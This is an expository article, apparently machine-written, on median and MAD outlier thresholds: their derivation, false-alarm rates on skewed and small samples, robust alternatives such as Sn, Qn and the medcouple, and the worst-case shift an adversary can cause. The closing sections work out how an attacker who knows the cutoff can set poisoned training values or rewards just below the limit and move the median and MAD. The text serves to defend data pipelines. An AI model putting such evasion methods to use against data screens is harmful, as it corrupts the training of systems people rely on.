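# Median and MAD outlier thresholds under adversarial manipulation of training data and rewards

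## What a median and MAD outlier rule does

An outlier is a value that lies far from the rest of the data. Analysts usually look for outliers before they compute anything else, because a few extreme values can badly distort an average or a fitted model. One popular rule measures how far each value lies from the median, divides that distance by a measure of spread called the median absolute deviation (MAD), and flags the value if the result exceeds a fixed number. The rule appeals to people who train machine-learning systems because it takes a few lines of code and one or two extreme values barely affect it. However, their data often come from strangers, some of whom may want the system to learn the wrong thing, and the rule was not designed to handle deliberate manipulation.

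### From the median to a cutoff

The median is the middle value of the sorted data, or the average of the two middle values if the number of values is even. The MAD is the median of the absolute differences between each value and the median. Roughly half the data lie within one MAD of the median.

Most people think about spread in standard deviations, so it helps to convert. Suppose the data follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The MAD is then the distance m for which a value has an even chance of landing between μ − m and μ + m. Because the curve is symmetric, a quarter of the probability lies above μ + m, which makes μ + m the upper quartile. The upper quartile of a normal distribution sits 0.6745 standard deviations above the mean. So m = 0.6745σ, and σ = m/0.6745 = 1.4826m. The scaled MAD is therefore 1.4826 times the MAD, and it estimates the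 standard deviation when the data are normal. Dividing by it gives the robust z-score:

robust z-score = (value − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The cutoff is the robust z-score, sign ignored, beyond which the rule flags a value. Common choices are 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5.

Sources define the MAD differently. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) includes the factor 1.4826 in the MAD, while *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) uses the raw MAD and multiplies the numerator of the score by 0.6745. Both methods give the same scores. Flagging values more than three raw MADs from the median, without either factor, is equivalent to using a cutoff of about 2 on those scores.

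Gauss described the MAD in 1816. Statisticians usually trace its modern use to Frank Hampel, whose *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) studied how much a small contamination of the data changes an estimate. Davies and Gather's *The identification of multiple outliers* (1993) built an outlier rule on a suggestion of Hampel's, and the median and MAD rule is still called the "Hampel identifier". The cutoff of 3.5 comes from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, who wrote for quality-control engineers and used simulated normal samples to help choose a value that clean data would seldom exceed.

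That cutoff is still in use. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) applied it to human ratings of machine-written translations and summaries in six Indian languages. The rule flagged 61 Bengali ratings of how well a summary covered its source, and no Hindi ratings on any criterion. The flagged ratings were unusual, but the counts do not show whether the Bengali raters were careless or a minority of them honestly disagreed with the rest.

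### Masking and swamping

An older rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Detecting outliers* (Leys, Ley and colleagues, 2013) reported that it was still common among researchers. The rule fails to flag 1000 in the sample 1, 3, 3, 6, 8, 10, 10, 1000.

| | Mean and standard deviation | Median and scaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 130.1 | 7 |
| Spread | 351.5 | 5.19 |
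| Upper limit at a cutoff of 3 | 1,184.6 | 22.6 |
| Score of the value 1000 | 2.47 | 191 |

The distances from the median are 6, 4, 4, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 993. Their median is 3.5, so the scaled MAD is 5.19. The median rule flags 1000 at any cutoff in use. The mean rule flags nothing, because 1000 pulls the mean towards itself and, more importantly, inflates the standard deviation the rule uses to measure distance.

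Making an outlier bigger does not help a mean rule flag it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin show why with a short calculation. Let n − 1 values all equal x and let the last equal x + ny. The mean is x + y, the standard deviation is y√n, and the last value's z-score is (n − 1)y divided by y√n, or (n − 1)/√n. Because y cancels, the z-score does not depend on how far the outlier is from the other values. This is also the largest z-score possible in any sample of n values. With eight values it is 2.47, so a mean rule with a cutoff of 2.5 or 3 will never flag anything in such a sample. A rule with a cutoff of 3 can flag a value only in samples of at least eleven.

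Masking is the failure to flag outliers because the outliers have distorted the rule. The number 1000 masks itself. Outliers can also mask each other, as in a sample of ten from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, where eight values lie between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. A standard test that compares the largest z-score with a critical value finds no outlier in this sample, because the largest z-score is 1.91 and the critical value is 2.29. With 8.3 removed, the same test flags 8.2 (2.6 against 2.215). The robust z-scores of 8.2 and 8.3 are about 26 each, so a median and MAD rule flags both without removing either first.

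Swamping is the opposite error, in which an outlier rule flags good values because corrupted ones have distorted it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate it with eleven measurements of the strength of gear teeth. One measurement is 1958 and the other ten run from 2185 to 2431. A test of whether the two lowest values are jointly outlying flags both 1958 and 2185, although 2185 is unremarkable. The median rule gives 1958 a robust z-score of −3.9 and 2185 a score of −1.0, so a cutoff of 3.5 correctly flags 1958 but not 2185.

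The median rule can still suffer from swamping. Values clustered around the median shrink the MAD, which raises the score of every other value. If more than half the values are identical, the MAD is zero and any value that differs from them has an infinite score.

### What a breakdown point of 50% promises

Robust statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted values that can make an estimate useless. A measure of centre is useless if corruption can move it arbitrarily far. A measure of spread can also fail by collapsing to zero. A single corrupted value can break the mean and the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is close to zero in a large sample. The median and the MAD have breakdown points of about 50%, and no sensible estimator does better, because once more than half the values are corrupted, the clean ones look like the outliers.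 In a sample of eight, for example, the median stays finite if three values go to infinity, but not if four do.

The 50% breakdown point means that the estimate stays finite as long as fewer than half the values are corrupted. It doesn't guarantee that the estimate stays accurate or that the rule finds the corrupted values. Suppose an attacker replaces the two 10s and the 1000 in the earlier set of eight numbers with three copies of 29. Three corrupted values in eight is below the breakdown point, and the median is still 7 while the MAD rises only from 3.5 to 5. But the scaled MAD is now 7.4, so the upper limit at a cutoff of 3 is 29.2, and all three corrupted values pass. The mean of the data that pass the screen is 13.5, compared with 5.9 for the original seven good values.

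### Dropping, clipping and down-weighting

The rule flags outliers but does not specify what to do with them. Iglewicz and Hoaglin wanted analysts to record every outlier and its cause, and to keep those whose cause they could not establish. Rousseeuw and Hubert also treat a flag as a reason to investigate. An automated pipeline that screens millions of items cannot investigate each one, so its designers choose a fixed treatment in advance.

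The simplest treatment is to drop the flagged value. In the eight-number example, this leaves seven values with a mean of 5.9. Another is to clip it, which means moving it back to the limit. At a cutoff of 3, 1000 becomes 22.6 and the mean of the eight values is 7.9, which is a little high but far below the raw mean of 130.1. Clipping makes sense when the flagged value probably carries some information, such as that the true value is large, even if its exact size is not credible.

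The remaining option is to give distant values less weight. The bisquare function, which John Tukey proposed, gives a value at distance d from the centre the weight (1 − (d/c)²)² up to a chosen distance c and zero beyond it, so the weight falls gradually to zero. With c set at nine raw MADs, as Iglewicz and Hoaglin do for one of their estimates, the value 1000 gets a weight of zero and the value 1 a weight of 0.93.

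The value that does the most harm depends on which of these treatments is used. If the screen drops values, a corrupted value does the most harm just inside the limit and none outside it. If the screen clips, a very large value does as much harm as one at the limit, so the adversary does not need to know where the limit is. Under the bisquare, the pull of a value is its distance times its weight, which peaks at c/√5, or about 45% of the way to c. In the example, that is a value of about 21, which does not look extreme.

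### Accidental errors and adversaries

Rousseeuw and Hubert's example of a bad value is a length of 6.31 recorded as 63.1. The rule works best on errors like this, because a misplaced decimal point does not depend on the cutoff and usually puts the value far from the rest of the data.

The median rule detects outliers, but corrupted values are not always outliers. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe a hypothetical sample of twenty measurements, four of which came from a wrongly set instrument. One of the four is 17.64 and stands out clearly. The other three are between 7.36 and 7.92, among the good values, so no rule that uses only distance could pick them out. Accidental errors often produce outliers, but an adversary can deliberately choose corrupted values that are not outliers.

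Theorists describe adversaries with contamination models, which all include a contamination fraction ε, the share of the data that the adversary controls. In Huber contamination, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each value comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution Q with probability ε. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) explains that the adversary may use knowledge of P and the algorithm to choose Q, but the corrupted values must be independent of one another. The adversary never sees the sample and cannot remove anything from it. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that ε fixes only the expected number of corrupted values in this model, so a particular sample may contain more.

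Strong contamination removes most of these restrictions. In the version defined in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), the adversary inspects a clean sample and then changes a fraction ε of it however it likes. Replacing values gives the adversary more power than adding them, because each replacement also deletes a good value of the adversary's choice. The three copies of 29 above were replacements, and two of them replaced the largest good values.

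*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) gives the standard guarantee for the median of corrupted data. If a strong adversary corrupts a fraction ε, below one third, of n values drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, then with probability at least 95% the median lies within a constant multiple of 1/√n + ε of the true mean. More data shrinks the 1/√n term but not the ε term, and no other estimator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The guarantee does not cover which values a cutoff will catch.

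Machine-learning researchers often call an adversary adaptive if they know the defence and shape the corruption to pass it. Theorists sometimes reserve the term for an adversary who has seen the sample. Suppose an attacker who knows the defence controls one of the eight numbers, and the screen drops everything above 22.6. If the attacker submits 1000, the screen discards it and the mean of the other seven values is 5.9. If the attacker submits 22 instead, the median and the MAD are unchanged, but the value has a robust z-score of 2.9, so it passes the screen and raises the mean to 7.9. The attacker does not necessarily need to see the other seven values to do this. In a large sample the median and the MAD settle close to fixed numbers, so someone who knows roughly what clean data look like can work out the limit beforehand. Huber's weaker adversary can therefore pass the screen too. The size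 of the distortion an attacker can cause this way depends on ε and the cutoff.

In machine learning, the values being screened come from several sources. A training example is one item a model learns from, such as an image with its label or a question with its answer. A model update is the gradient or change in parameters that one participant sends when many machines train a model together. A reward is a number that scores an action or response in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, which training adjusts to collect more reward.

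The median and MAD rule needs a single number for each item. A reward is already one, but applying the rule to an image or a gradient with millions of entries requires first reducing it to one number, such as its length or its distance from similar items. Two objects with the same number get the same robust z-score, however much they differ otherwise.

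## False alarms and misses on natural data

Even on data that nobody has manipulated, an outlier rule can flag good values (false alarms) and pass bad ones (misses). The usual cutoffs of 2 to 3.5 come from the normal distribution, and their error rates are quite different on data with another distribution, or in very small or very large samples.

### Error rates on normal data

In a large normal sample, the median is close to the mean and the scaled MAD is close to the standard deviation. The rule therefore flags a share of good values roughly equal to the probability that a normal value falls beyond the cutoff.

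| Cutoff | Share of good values flagged | Flags in a million good values | Clean samples of 100 with a false alarm | Clean samples of 1,000 with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 45,500 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 12,400 | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 2,700 | 24% | 93% |
| 3.5 | 0.05% | 465 | 4.5% | 37% |

The last two columns follow from the first. If each good value has a chance p of crossing the cutoff, a clean sample of n values contains at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Because the share of good values flagged doesn't depend on sample size, larger samples produce more false alarms.

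How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged value. A pipeline that drops 2,700 good training examples out of a million loses very little. But if each flag leads to an investigation or an accusation of cheating, 2,700 false alarms are a serious problem, and the operator may prefer a cutoff that would seldom flag even one of a million clean values.

### Setting the error rate for the whole sample

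Davies and Gather built such a cutoff in *The identification of multiple outliers*. They defined an outlier by its position relative to the distribution of the good data. The analyst first chooses α, the acceptable chance of any false alarm in the whole sample, and then works out how rarely a single good value may cross the line. For n independent values, the error rate for each one is

αₙ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

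The outlier region is the part of the number line far from the centre where a good value lands with probability αₙ. With α at 5% and 100 values, αₙ is about 0.05%. With α still at 5%, the expected number of good values in the region is about 0.051 for any sample of ten or more (Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius, 2019, *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models*).

The drawback is more misses, as the next table shows. The cutoffs are based on the true mean and standard deviation of the good data, which the analyst is assumed to know. The miss rates are for bad values that follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the good data but a mean four standard deviations away.

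| Sample size | Cutoff for a 5% chance of any false alarm | Bad values missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.80 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.47 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 93% |

By this standard, Iglewicz and Hoaglin's cutoff of 3.5 is almost exactly right for a sample of 100 but far too low for a million values, which would need a cutoff of 5.45. That higher cutoff would miss nearly all of these bad values.

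In practice the analyst has to estimate the centre and spread from the same sample, which makes the largest score vary more. The cutoff then has no simple formula, so analysts find it by simulation. They draw many clean samples of size n, compute the largest robust z-score in each, and take the value that 95% of these maxima fall below. *Contextual Information Retrieval based on Algorithmic Information Theory and Statistical Outlier Detection* (2007) finds its cutoff this way. It measures distances between texts and keeps the outliers that are abnormally close as the relevant results.

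The same idea works for other distributions and rules. Rehage and Kuhnt wrote software that returns the outlier region for a named distribution, and Dovoedo (2011) derived boxplot limits that control the chance of at least one false alarm. For all of these methods, the analyst has to specify what distribution the good data follow.

Davies and Gather count any value in the outlier region as an outlier, including a good value that lands there by chance. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius call a value from a different source a contaminant, wherever it lies. A cutoff finds only the contaminants that land in the outlier region.

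### Skewed and heavy-tailed data

Many natural quantities are skewed, with most values small and a few large. A simple example is the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time between random events. If the mean is 1, a value exceeds x with probability e^(−x), so the median is ln 2, or 0.693. The MAD is the distance m for which half the values lie between 0.693 − m and 0.693 + m. This means eᵐ − e^(−m) = 1, so m = 0.481. The scaled MAD is 0.713, and a cutoff of 3 puts the upper limit at 0.693 + 3 × 0.713 = 2.83. A good value exceeds this limit with probability e^(−2.83), or 5.9%, about 22 times the rate for normal data.

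All of these false alarms are on the high side. The smallest possible value, zero, has a robust z-score of only −0.97, so the rule cannot flag an implausibly small value. Dropping the flagged values lowers the mean of clean exponential data from 1 to 0.82, while clipping them to the limit lowers it only to 0.94.

The Cauchy distribution is symmetric, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or standard deviation. Its median is 0 and its MAD is 1. A cutoff of 3 allows values up to 4.45 from the median, and 14% of good values lie beyond that. The log-normal distribution in the table, whose logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of 1, has a false-alarm rate between those of the normal and Cauchy distributions.

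| Good values flagged at a cutoff of | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| Exponential | 12.0% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Log-normal | 15.4% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 7.9% |
| Cauchy | 20.7% | 16.8% | 14.1% | 12.1% |

Raising the cutoff from 2 to 3.5 cuts the false alarm rate by a factor of about 100 on normal data, but by less than half on Cauchy data. Reducing the Cauchy rate to 0.27% would require a cutoff of about 159.

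False alarms on skewed data weaken one common argument for the median and MAD rule. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) follows Leys and colleagues in preferring the MAD and sets its limit at three MADs from the median. It gives three objections to using the mean and standard deviation: the data might not be normal, outliers distort both estimates, and the method rarely detects anything in a small sample. The median and MAD address the distortion and the small-sample problem, but not non-normality. On clean exponential data, the mean rule with a cutoff of 3 flags 1.8% of good values, and the median rule flags about three times as many. This is because the MAD depends on the middle half of the data, which carries little information about how far the tail extends.

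Bardet and Dimby (2015), in *A new non-parametric detector of univariate outliers for distributions with unbounded support*, measured how often the median rule flags at least one value in a clean sample. They generated 20,000 clean samples from each of seven distributions and applied the rule with a cutoff of 3. In samples of 100, at least one value was flagged in 99.5% of the exponential samples and in every log-normal and Cauchy sample. The lowest rate was 16%, for a Weibull distribution with light tails, and it rose to 66% in samples of 1,000.

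They also tried a cutoff for the whole sample, similar to Davies and Gather's, aiming for a false alarm in 0.7% of clean samples. They calculated it for the absolute values of normally distributed data. On such data, 2.3% of samples of 100 and 0.8% of samples of 1,000 had a false alarm. On exponential data, the rates were 62% and 99%. A larger sample makes the problem worse because it needs a higher cutoff, which depends on the shape of the distribution further out in the tail, where the analyst has the fewest values to check it against.

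### Small samples and unstable cutoffs

In small samples, the scaled MAD tends to underestimate the standard deviation. With three values, for example, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbours, and on normal data the scaled MAD averages only about two thirds of the true standard deviation. This makes the outlier scores too large, so the rule raises more false alarms than expected at its cutoff.

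Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, estimated this bias from ten million simulated normal samples at each size from 2 to 100. Dividing the scaled MAD by 1 + Aₙ corrects it, where Aₙ is the average relative error at that sample size. For samples larger than 100, they fitted the formula Aₙ = −0.762/n − 0.864/n², which puts the uncorrected error below 1%. The correction therefore matters mostly for samples of a few dozen or fewer. Some backdoor detectors use samples this small because they compare one score for each class a model can predict.

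The MAD still varies between samples after its average is corrected. Statisticians measure this variation with efficiency, the variance of the best estimator divided by the variance of the one in use. On normal data the MAD is 37% as efficient as the standard deviation, as Park and colleagues note, so it needs about 2.7 times as many values to reach the same precision.

In a normal sample of 100, the scaled MAD has a standard error of about 12%, compared with 7% for the standard deviation. The scaled MAD can easily be 23% too low or too high, which makes a nominal cutoff of 3 equivalent to a true cutoff between 2.3 and 3.7. The share of good values flagged then ranges from about 2% to 0.02%. Low estimates add more false alarms than high ones remove, so the average rate is above the nominal 0.27%.

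Time series analysts often create small samples on purpose. *How to spot outliers* (2026) describes a filter that compares each day's value with the median and scaled MAD of the days just before and after it. The filter can detect a value that is unusual for its week but ordinary for the year. But a window of a week or two is a very small sample, so a cutoff from a normal table poorly predicts how the filter will behave. In the framework, users calibrate the cutoff empirically instead.

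### When more than half the values are equal

The rule fails if more than half the values are identical, because the MAD is then zero. Suppose 100 people report how many times they contacted a help desk. Sixty say 0, twenty say 1, twelve say 2, five say 3 and three say 4. The median and the MAD are both 0. At any cutoff, the rule flags all 40 people who contacted the help desk, unless the software stops with a division-by-zero error.

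Counts, ratings on a short scale and heavily rounded measurements often look like this, and so do the pass-or-fail rewards used to train some language models. An adversary may also be able to shrink the MAD deliberately by adding values near the median.

One fix is to measure spread with the interquartile range, which uses more of the data. It is the distance between the lower quartile, which a quarter of the data lie below, and the upper quartile, which a quarter lie above. For the help desk, it is 1. John Tukey's boxplot rule flags values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile or below the lower one. Here the upper limit is 2.5, so the rule flags the eight people who answered 3 or 4.

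Another option is the average distance from the median, which is 0.71 in this example. Multiplying it by 1.2533 estimates the standard deviation of normal data, and a cutoff of 3 flags the same eight people. But a single enormous value can inflate this average without limit, a weakness the MAD was meant to remove.

Neither repair can show whether the eight people are outliers in any useful sense. For data like these, it may be better to model the counts directly or to set a limit based on knowledge of the subject.

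### Repairs for skewed data

The simplest way to handle skewed data is to transform them before computing the median and MAD. The logarithm of a log-normal variable is normal, so taking logarithms lowers the false alarm rate at a cutoff of 3 from 9.7% to 0.27%. The log transform requires positive values whose logarithms are symmetrically distributed.

#### Separate MADs

A second approach, sometimes called the double MAD, measures the spread separately on each side of the median. The MAD for high values is the median distance from the median to the values above it, and the MAD for low values is calculated the same way from the values below it.

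For the exponential distribution, the upper MAD is 0.693 and the lower MAD is 0.405. At a cutoff of 3, the double MAD raises the upper limit from 2.83 to 3.78 and reduces the share of good values flagged from 5.9% to 2.3%, which is still more than eight times the rate for normally distributed data. The double MAD does not help with the Cauchy distribution, because that distribution is symmetric.

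The upper MAD is also less robust than the ordinary MAD, which withstands corruption of almost half the data. The upper MAD is the distance from the median to the upper quartile, so corrupted values that are all on the high side can make it arbitrarily large once they make up more than a quarter of the data.

#### The boxplot and the medcouple

The boxplot rule has a breakdown point of 25%. It flags about 0.7% of normal data and 4.8% of exponential data. In 2008, Hubert and Vandervieren adjusted the rule by using the medcouple, a measure of skewness, to extend the limit on the side with the longer tail.

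To compute the medcouple, the analyst pairs each value below the median with each value above it. For each pair, the calculation subtracts the lower value's distance from the median from the upper value's distance, and divides by the gap between the two values. If the lower value is 2 below the median and the upper value is 6 above it, the result is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The medcouple (MC) is the median of these results over all pairs. It lies between −1 and 1, and equals zero when the distribution is symmetric. For data with a longer upper tail, the adjusted upper limit is

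upper quartile + 1.5 × e^(3 × MC) × interquartile range

The exponential distribution has a medcouple of exactly one third, so the multiplier 1.5 becomes 1.5 × e, or about 4.08. This raises the limit from 3.03 to 5.87 and reduces the share of good values flagged from 4.8% to 0.28%.

The adjustment works less well when the data are heavy-tailed as well as skewed. In Bardet and Dimby's clean samples of 100, the adjusted boxplot raised a false alarm in 34% of exponential samples, 71% of log-normal samples and 98% of Cauchy samples. In samples of 1,000, the figures were 90%, 100% and 100%. The medcouple measures skewness, and two equally skewed distributions can have very different extremes.

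#### Sn and Qn

Rousseeuw and Croux proposed two other replacements for the MAD in *Alternatives to the Median Absolute Deviation* (1993). Both measure distances between pairs of values, so neither needs an estimate of the data's centre.

For Sn, the analyst finds each value's median distance from the other values, takes the median of those results, and multiplies by 1.1926. For Qn, the analyst sorts the distances between all pairs, takes the one a quarter of the way up the list, and multiplies by 2.2219. The constants make the estimates match the standard deviation of normal data. Qn needs a further correction in small samples, and *Qn*, the manual page for Croux, Rousseeuw and Maechler's software, gives different formulas for odd and even sample sizes.

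Sn and Qn both keep the MAD's 50% breakdown point and vary less on normal data, with efficiencies of 58% for Sn and 82% for Qn. In a sample of 100, the standard error falls from 12% for the MAD to about 9% for Sn and 8% for Qn. Qn resists outliers because it uses a low point on the sorted list of distances between pairs of points. Park and colleagues also study the Shamos estimator, which uses the median of the same distances. It is slightly more efficient than Qn, at 86%, but its breakdown point is only 29%.

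Sn and Qn do not measure distance from a centre, but on the exponential distribution they produce more false alarms than the MAD. Jones (2016), in *Detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data*, argues that Sn solves the problem of skewness because it does not rely on a centre. His rule flags a value if its median distance from the other values is more than three times Sn. On the exponential distribution, that rule flags 6.2% of good values, compared with 5.9% for the MAD. Replacing the MAD with Qn gives 7.3%. Both Sn and Qn describe the typical spacing of the data without treating the long tail differently from the short one.

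| Rule | Good normal values flagged | Good exponential values flagged | Breakdown point of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD, cutoff 3 | 0.27% | 5.9% | 50% |
| Double MAD, cutoff 3 | 0.27% | 2.3% | 25% |
| Boxplot | 0.7% | 4.8% | 25% |
| Boxplot adjusted by the medcouple | 0.7% | 0.28% | 25% |
| Sn, cutoff 3 | 0.27% | 6.2% | 50% |
| Qn, cutoff 3 | 0.27% | 7.3% | 50% |

The rules that adapt to skewness break down at 25% contamination. They estimate the shape of each tail from the values on that side, so bad values there have more influence over the limit.

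Higher efficiency on clean data does not guarantee better detection either. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius illustrate their own method with 20 values, of which 13 come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and seven are outliers between 5.5 and 20 in size. The scaled MAD of the whole sample is 1.02, very close to the true value, while Qn is 1.96. With a cutoff of 3.5, the MAD rule flags all seven outliers and no good values, but the same rule with Qn flags only three. Qn has not broken down, but it is nearly doubled because it is based on the distance about a quarter of the way up the sorted list of distances between pairs of values. Only 78 of the 190 pairs consist of two good values, so that point is well over halfway up the list of good pairs.

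### Simulated comparisons of the rules

Jones tested eight rules on a realistic problem from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli. Experimenters estimate a threshold for each person, such as the faintest sound they can detect, but some participants are non-compliant and give useless data because they are bored or did not understand the task. Jones simulated each observer's responses trial by trial. Non-compliant observers had higher and more variable thresholds on average and more lapses of attention. He used groups of 8, 32 and 128 observers, varied the non-compliant share from 0 to 50%, and ran each combination 2,000 times.

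In groups of 32, a mean rule with a cutoff of 3 missed the great majority of the non-compliant observers. Lowering the cutoff to 2 caught more of them but produced many false alarms when few or no observers were non-compliant. The interquartile range rules worked well until about 20% of observers were non-compliant and then deteriorated, as their 25% breakdown point would suggest. The MAD and Sn rules, both with a cutoff of 3, performed similarly to each other and still found most of the non-compliant observers when the proportion was well above 20%.

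In groups of eight, most of the other rules could not identify more than one non-compliant observer. The MAD and Sn rules still worked but raised more false alarms when few or no observers were non-compliant, which fits the small-sample bias described above. Jones suggested that adjusting the cutoff for sample size might help but did not test this.

Jones concluded that Sn was the best method and the MAD a viable alternative. The evidence strongly supports using either one instead of the mean, at least for this kind of experiment. It only weakly supports choosing Sn over the MAD, since the two performed about equally and Jones based his preference on the argument about skewness. He also tested each rule with one or two conventional cutoffs, so part of the difference between rules may come from how strict those cutoffs were.

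Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius ran 100,000 simulations per setting and counted misses and false alarms separately. Their method scores each value with the median and Qn, then tests the five most extreme scores together against what theory predicts for clean data. If all five look suspicious, it removes the most extreme value and repeats the test. They report that the method usually detected more outliers than Davies and Gather's rule and several older tests.

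A low miss rate is not enough if a test also flags good values. Hawkins's method, one of the older tests, uses the mean and standard deviation, and the analyst must state the maximum number of outliers in advance. With that maximum set at five and one distant outlier among 100 normal values, the method found the outlier but also flagged about four good values on average.

To handle heavy tails, Bardet and Dimby's detector sorts the data and looks for a jump between neighbouring values near the top that is unusually large compared with the other jumps there. On clean samples of 100 values, it raised a false alarm between 0.7% and 1.8% of the time for all seven distributions tested, including the Cauchy.

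They then added 10 to each of the five largest values. The new detector flagged at least one value in 81% of log-normal samples but only 7% of Cauchy samples. A MAD rule with a cutoff based on full knowledge of the distribution did so in 2% and 1%, respectively. Knowing the distribution fixes the false alarms, but it requires a cutoff so high that the rule almost always misses a shift of 10. The new detector's weakness is that it depends on a gap between the good and bad values. Adding 10 to the largest values always leaves such a gap, but there would be none if the bad values began where the good ones end.

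In all three comparisons, the researchers created the bad values themselves, so they knew which values were bad. They also chose values that tended to be far from the rest.

### The case against automatic exclusion

Many scientists distrust rules that remove data automatically, partly because they can create false findings. Suppose a researcher compares two groups drawn from the same normal distribution, removes outliers from each group based on distance from its own median, and runs an ordinary t-test on the remaining data. The false positive rate should be 5%, but in large samples with a cutoff of 2 it is about 12%.

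This happens because the limits move with the data. If one group's values happen to be high, its median is also high, so the screen keeps more of its high values and drops more of its low ones. Screening therefore reduces the spread within each group but preserves the accidental difference between them. For n values with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the screened mean is about 1.30/n, but the t-test estimates it as 0.81/n, which makes the t-statistic about 27% too large. The effect is smaller at higher cutoffs, where the rate of false findings is about 7% at 2.5 and 5.6% at 3.

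Researchers can make the problem much worse by choosing the rule after seeing the results. Jones warns that with so many rules available, an unscrupulous researcher can pick whichever gives the desired answer. An honest researcher can do the same without noticing, for example by trying a stricter cutoff only when the first result is disappointing.

Researchers are usually advised to publicly register their rule, including the cutoff and what happens to a flagged value, before they collect data. This prevents them from choosing the rule later, but it doesn't remove the 12%, which comes from a single fixed rule. Screening the two groups together, with one median and one MAD, addresses that part of the problem because the same limits then apply to both groups.

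Jones recommends excluding a flagged value only if there is independent evidence against it, such as the experimenter's notes, and running every analysis with and without the flagged values. A laboratory with 32 participants can do both, but a pipeline that screens millions of training examples can usually do only the second. Publishing the rule keeps researchers honest, but it also reveals the threshold to adversaries.

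## How far corrupted values can move the cutoff

An adversary who knows the cutoff can keep corrupted values below it and can also use them to move the limits, because the rule calculates its limits from the median and the MAD of the data it screens. The effect is easiest to calculate for a large sample whose good values follow a standard normal distribution. If that sample has no corrupted values, a cutoff of 3 puts the limits at −3 and 3.

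### The worst shift of the median

Under Huber contamination, an attacker who wants to raise the median should put every corrupted value above it. It doesn't matter how far above, because the median depends only on how many values lie on each side. Half of all the data must then lie below the new median m, and all of that half is good. Good values make up a share 1 − ε of the data, and a share Φ(m) of them lie below m, where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal value is less than m. This gives

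(1 − ε) × Φ(m) = 1/2

so m is the normal quantile of 1/(2(1 − ε)), the point below which that share of a normal distribution lies. If ε is 10%, the share is 1/1.8, or 0.556, and the median moves by 0.14.

Croux and Haesbroeck, in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, give a general reason why attacks of this kind are the worst case. If raising a data value can never lower an estimate, the attacker shifts it most by sending every corrupted value to infinity on the same side. Some estimators lack this property, such as the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains half the data. This midpoint ignores a distant cluster, so corrupted values shift it most when they are at a moderate distance.

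A maximum-bias curve plots the worst possible error against ε. For the median, it starts with a slope of about 1.25 and goes to infinity at the breakdown point of 50%. Two methods with the same breakdown point can have very different curves below it. *The identification of multiple outliers* makes a similar point about outlier rules, some of which share the highest possible breakdown point but perform differently in the worst case.

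Huber proved in 1964 that the median has the lowest maximum-bias curve of any estimator that shifts along with the data. His formula for the median's maximum bias matches simulation even when contamination is heavy. In *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), the median approached 0.97 in large samples when 40% of the values were outliers. The formula also gives 0.97, the normal quantile at 1/1.2.

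A strong adversary, who replaces good values instead of adding bad ones, can move the median further. If the data are normal, replacing a fraction ε of the values, all low, with high ones moves the median to the 1/2 + ε quantile, which is 0.25 standard deviations above the true median when ε is 10%.

### The largest MAD

The attack that moves the median furthest also produces the largest MAD. Half of all the data must lie within one MAD of the median. If every corrupted value lies further out than that, the good values have to supply the whole half, so the MAD s satisfies

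(1 − ε) × [Φ(m + s) − Φ(m − s)] = 1/2

With ε at 10%, the interval from m − s to m + s must contain 55.6% of the good values instead of 50%. This alone would raise the MAD from 0.674 to 0.765. The interval is also centred on 0.14, slightly away from where the good values are densest, so it must be a little wider, which raises the MAD to 0.772. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives a scaled MAD of 1.14.

No other arrangement of the corrupted values produces a larger MAD. Any corrupted value inside the interval would count toward the points the interval must contain, so the interval could be narrower, and no attack can push the median further from the centre of the good data.

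A different estimate of spread would not necessarily do better. *Bias Robust Estimation of Scale* (Martin and Zamar, 1993) showed that a scaled MAD comes close to the smallest worst-case bias within one standard class of joint estimates of centre and spread. In a larger class, the best choice was close to the scaled length of the shortest half of the data.

### Values just inside the limit

An attacker who wants to distort the mean of the accepted data should make the corrupted values as large as possible while still passing the screen. The cutoff depends on the corrupted values, but once they are more than one MAD above the median, moving them further out changes neither the median nor the MAD. The attacker can therefore calculate the cutoff first and then put every corrupted value just below it.

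With ε at 10% and a cutoff of 3, the upper limit is 0.14 + 3 × 1.145 = 3.57. The corrupted values make up a tenth of the data, so they raise the mean by about a tenth of 3.57, or 0.36.

| Contamination fraction | Shift of the median | Scaled MAD | Upper limit at a cutoff of 3 | Shift of the accepted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
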